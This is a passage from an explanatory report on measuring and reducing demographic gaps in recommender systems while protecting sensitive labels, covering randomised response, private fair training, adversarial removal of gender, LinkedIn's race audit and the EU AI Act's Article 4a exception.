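The correction removes the systematic error but not the random error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the random labels typically shift the estimated gap by about 0.008, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.05.

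The method fails for a group of 100 among 10,000 others. About 73 members would report belonging to the group, as would 2,689 outsiders, wrongly. The estimated size of the group would typically be off by 96, and about one time in seven it would be negative. With a trusted operator at the same ε, the noise would shift this group's average by only about 0.01.

Mozannar and colleagues also prove a limit on the error in the estimated gap. It is proportional to

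C² / (q²√n),

where *n* is the number of people and *q* is the share of them in the smallest combination of group and true outcome. With two groups, C = e^ε / (e^ε − 1). Halving *q* makes the limit four times as large, and compensating for this takes 16 times as many people. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 makes the limit about 44 times as large.

With this method, a device can randomise the label once and reuse the result, so further audits reveal nothing more about the label. LinkedIn considered storing randomised answers but rejected the idea, partly because it didn't want to keep a table of deliberately falsified race data.

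The privacy guarantee covers only the label. An operator who also holds a user's film ratings can often guess her gender from them, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 in the attack on MovieLens. If that guess agrees with a randomised label at ε = 1, and their errors are independent, an observer who started with even odds would be about 89% certain of her gender.

A service could instead ask volunteers for their true group labels. Mozannar and colleagues show that this can work if, among people in the same group with the same true outcome, willingness to answer is unrelated to the system's results. That condition could easily fail in a recommender. If women who get poor recommendations tend to ignore the survey, the women who answer will have better recommendations than women on average, and the service will underestimate how much worse women's recommendations are than men's.

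### Training fair models with private labels

Jagielski and colleagues assume a trusted operator who knows the true group labels but must not reveal them through the model. Their first algorithm takes a trained classifier, measures its error rates in each group, and changes some of its answers at random so that the rates match. The second trains the classifier through a game between a learner that seeks accuracy and an auditor that penalises unequal error rates. Both algorithms add noise to the calculations that use group labels.

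These algorithms protect only the sensitive trait, as does a later method in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (Lowy et al., 2022). In a recommender, such a guarantee could hide Chloe's gender but not which films she watched, so the operator would need a separate guarantee for her viewing history.

Mozannar and colleagues train a fair classifier from randomised labels in two steps.

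1. They use half of the data to train a classifier whose error rates are nearly equal across the reported groups.
2. They use the other half to estimate its error rates in the true groups, with the correction described above, and adjust its answers to make those rates equal.

They tested this on 48,842 census records, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and comparing men with women. The second step reduced discrimination at every privacy level, but it also reduced accuracy, especially when ε was small. Without the second step, the classifier stayed accurate at small ε because the labels were too noisy for the fairness requirement to have any effect. High accuracy could therefore mean that the fairness requirement wasn't working.

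A service that treats the reported labels as true can also wrongly conclude that it has closed a gap. In the example with 10,000 women and 10,000 men, suppose the service improves the recommendations of everyone who reports "woman" by 0.023. The two reported groups now have equal averages, so the audit shows no gap. But only 73% of women get the improvement, along with 27% of men, so the real gap falls only from 0.05 to 0.039. Mozannar and colleagues warn that careless use of noisy labels can create such an illusion of fairness.

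These three methods are for classifiers. An operator could try to adapt them by replacing error rates with NDCG, but a recommender ranks thousands of items for each person, and changing one item's position moves others. *Privacy-preserving fair item ranking*, a 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues cited by Müllner and colleagues, uses differentially private user data to correct recommendations and make them fairer. As the title indicates, it addresses fairness to items, so it doesn't solve the problem of comparing women with men.

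A recommender may not need to know a user's group when it makes a list. Taturyan and colleagues use group labels to learn a fair ranking method, which then ranks items without the user's label. A service could therefore learn from people who agreed to share their gender and apply the result to everyone, if the volunteers are typical. Their method can also set a target for recommendation quality in each category of items, such as managerial jobs, so that the service can't close a gap by making recommendations worse for both groups.

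They also prove that two groups get equal average quality exactly when the overall average stays the same however the mix of groups changes. This suggests a way to audit without individual labels, although they don't propose it for that purpose. Suppose women make up 40% of users in one region and 60% in another, and the overall averages are 0.38 and 0.36. If the regions are otherwise alike, dividing the 0.02 difference in averages by the 0.2 difference in the share of women gives a gap of 0.1 between men and women. Real regions differ in many other ways, so a gap calculated like this could be a warning sign but wouldn't prove that the groups are treated unequally.

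### Removing the trait from the model

A service can also try to remove information about gender or age from its model. This can help protect privacy, because an attacker can no longer read the trait from the model, and might also improve fairness, because the model can't use the trait to treat people differently. Müllner and colleagues note that privacy and fairness can both require hiding a user's data from the recommender, but that correlations in the remaining data may still reveal age or gender.

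In adversarial training, the recommender learns alongside a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess the trait.

1. The recommender turns a user's history into a vector.
2. The adversary guesses the user's gender from the vector and learns from its mistakes.
3. The recommender learns to predict the user's choices well while making the adversary's guesses worse.

In adversarial training, which Ganhör and colleagues applied to recommendations in 2022, the recommender minimises its own prediction error minus λ times the error of an adversary that tries to infer gender. A larger λ hides gender more thoroughly but limits how accurate the recommendations can be, because some information about taste is also information about gender. Similar training against membership inference attacks also reduced accuracy somewhat.

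This method provides no differential privacy guarantee (ε), so a stronger attacker might still infer gender from the vector. It also doesn't hide gender in the user's original history. Training the adversary requires gender labels, so the service must first collect gender from at least some users.

The alternative is masking, which changes the data before training. Weinsberg and colleagues' *BlurMe* (2012) inferred gender from users' ratings, then altered the ratings to obscure it. A later method by Escobedo and colleagues makes users' histories less stereotypical.

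But hiding a trait doesn't ensure that women and men get equally good recommendations, and can even preserve a large gap between them. Suppose 800 men all want film A, 200 women all want film B, and the service recommends one film to each person.

| Recommendations | Can an observer tell a user's gender? | Recall for men | Recall for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film A for everyone | No | 100% | 0% |
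| Each person's preferred film | Yes, with certainty | 100% | 100% |

The first system hides gender perfectly but is useless to women. The second treats both groups equally well, but each recommendation reveals the user's gender. Similarly, Mozannar and colleagues point out that a classifier's error rates can differ between groups even if the information it uses is unrelated to group membership.

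The two aims are compatible if the list has room for two films. The service can recommend both films to everyone in random order, which reveals nothing about gender and gives everyone an average NDCG of 0.82. People lose some accuracy because their film is in second place half the time. With thousands of films, a list long enough to suit both groups could be much less useful.

### How LinkedIn measures gaps by race

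LinkedIn first tried to correct its survey results statistically, because the members who answer may differ from those who don't. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but the size of the bias was hard to estimate accurately. LinkedIn's current system combines the survey with BISG, a method that uses US census data to estimate a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and location.

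BISG gives each person a probability for each of six categories. If *pᵢ* is the probability that member *i* belongs to a group and *xᵢ* is her recommendation score, the estimate of the group's average is

Σ pᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

A member with a 70% probability of being Hispanic therefore counts as 0.7 of a person in the Hispanic average.

Two teams work together so that neither sees a member's identity, estimated race and recommendation score together.

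1. The responsible AI team calculates the probabilities, encrypts them and deletes the readable copy.
2. The product team encrypts the members' recommendation scores.
3. The teams match the two sets of records through encrypted member numbers, then delete those numbers.
4. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have identities attached. It uses them to weight the scores and adds up the results while the scores remain encrypted.
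5. The product team decrypts only the totals.

Step 4 uses homomorphic encryption, which allows some calculations on encrypted numbers.

LinkedIn also applies randomised response to the survey answers at ε = 4.5, which leaves 94.7% of them unchanged. An observer who saw one of these answers, and had previously considered all six categories equally likely, could be 94.7% certain of the member's race. If the system draws new noise for each audit, as deleting the data afterwards suggests, ten audits could bring the total ε to 45. Most of the protection therefore comes from encryption, deletion and rules about who may run an audit. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 would be high if randomised response were the only protection.

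LinkedIn audited two live systems. The first ranks members, and the audit grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American members together and compared them with everyone else. It found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six places. The second recommends items, apparently jobs, and the audit compared its NDCG across all six categories. The confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn classed the bias as low.

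Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that groups get equal quality. For example, 95% intervals of 0.30 ± 0.06 and 0.40 ± 0.06 overlap, but a direct test would find a significant difference between the two averages. Every group in the second audit scored below 80% of the NDCG for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the scores were lower because the audit left out people outside the US and people in states with stricter privacy laws, so its results may not apply to all users.

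Using probabilities can also make a gap look too small. Suppose a group makes up 80% of one neighbourhood and 20% of another of equal size. Its members have an average NDCG of 0.30 wherever they live, and everyone else has 0.40. The neighbourhood averages are then 0.32 and 0.38. If we know only where people live, the formula gives group averages of 0.332 and 0.368, so the gap appears to be 0.036 instead of 0.10.

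The formula would be correct if quality depended only on the information used to estimate race, such as location. Osoba and colleagues argue that weighting handles uncertain cases correctly, but also list biased estimates as a known limitation of the method. Mozannar and colleagues warn that such estimates can understate discrimination. LinkedIn's finding of low bias is encouraging, but the audit could therefore have missed a real gap.

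The choice of data for the estimates also matters for fairness. Leaving out location slightly improved the estimates overall but made them worse for smaller groups, so LinkedIn kept it.

Osoba and colleagues also describe systems at two other companies. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures differences in how often hosts accept bookings. Instead of differential privacy, it uses an outside partner and *k*-anonymity, which makes each record look the same as several others. Meta measures how fairly it delivers adverts, also using BISG, and adds differentially private noise to the combined results.

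LinkedIn's researchers consider their privacy guarantee stronger than Meta's because they add noise to survey answers before any calculation. But that noise doesn't protect members' recommendation scores or the race estimates of people who never took the survey. Adding noise to the published averages could protect those as well.

### What EU law allows

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to special categories of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. A service therefore doesn't need a special exception to audit gaps by gender or age, though it must still follow the ordinary rules for personal data.

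The EU widened an exception for the special categories in its AI Act, with effect from 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The earlier rule, which van Bekkum (2024) examined in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. The EU explains in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that harmful bias can also arise in other systems and from the actions of the organisations that use them.

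The new rule, Article 4a, can apply to ordinary recommenders. The amended Act's definition of an AI system, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that infer how to generate "recommendations". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* page, the rule allows providers and users of other AI systems to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

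A job site that shows fewer good jobs to people of one ethnicity would have a strong case that the bias is serious enough. A film service with slightly worse suggestions for one religious group would probably find this harder to show. The article gives particular weight to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, which includes many recommenders because they learn from clicks on their own suggestions.

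The service must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The service limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the service documents that access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The service deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
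- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a doesn't mention differential privacy, but the methods in this section could help to meet the second condition. They could also make the exception harder to use, because the first condition rules out using sensitive data if a service can find the bias with anonymised data. The ban on sharing could prevent an arrangement like Airbnb's if the outside partner had access to the sensitive data. LinkedIn's practice of deleting the data after each audit fits the rules better, although BISG depends on US census data and would need a local equivalent in Europe.

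National Law Review reports that in January 2026 two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and the EDPS, called for the exception to have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

The wider exception allows providers of ordinary recommenders to look for bias but doesn't require it. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias and correct it, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July changes moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.
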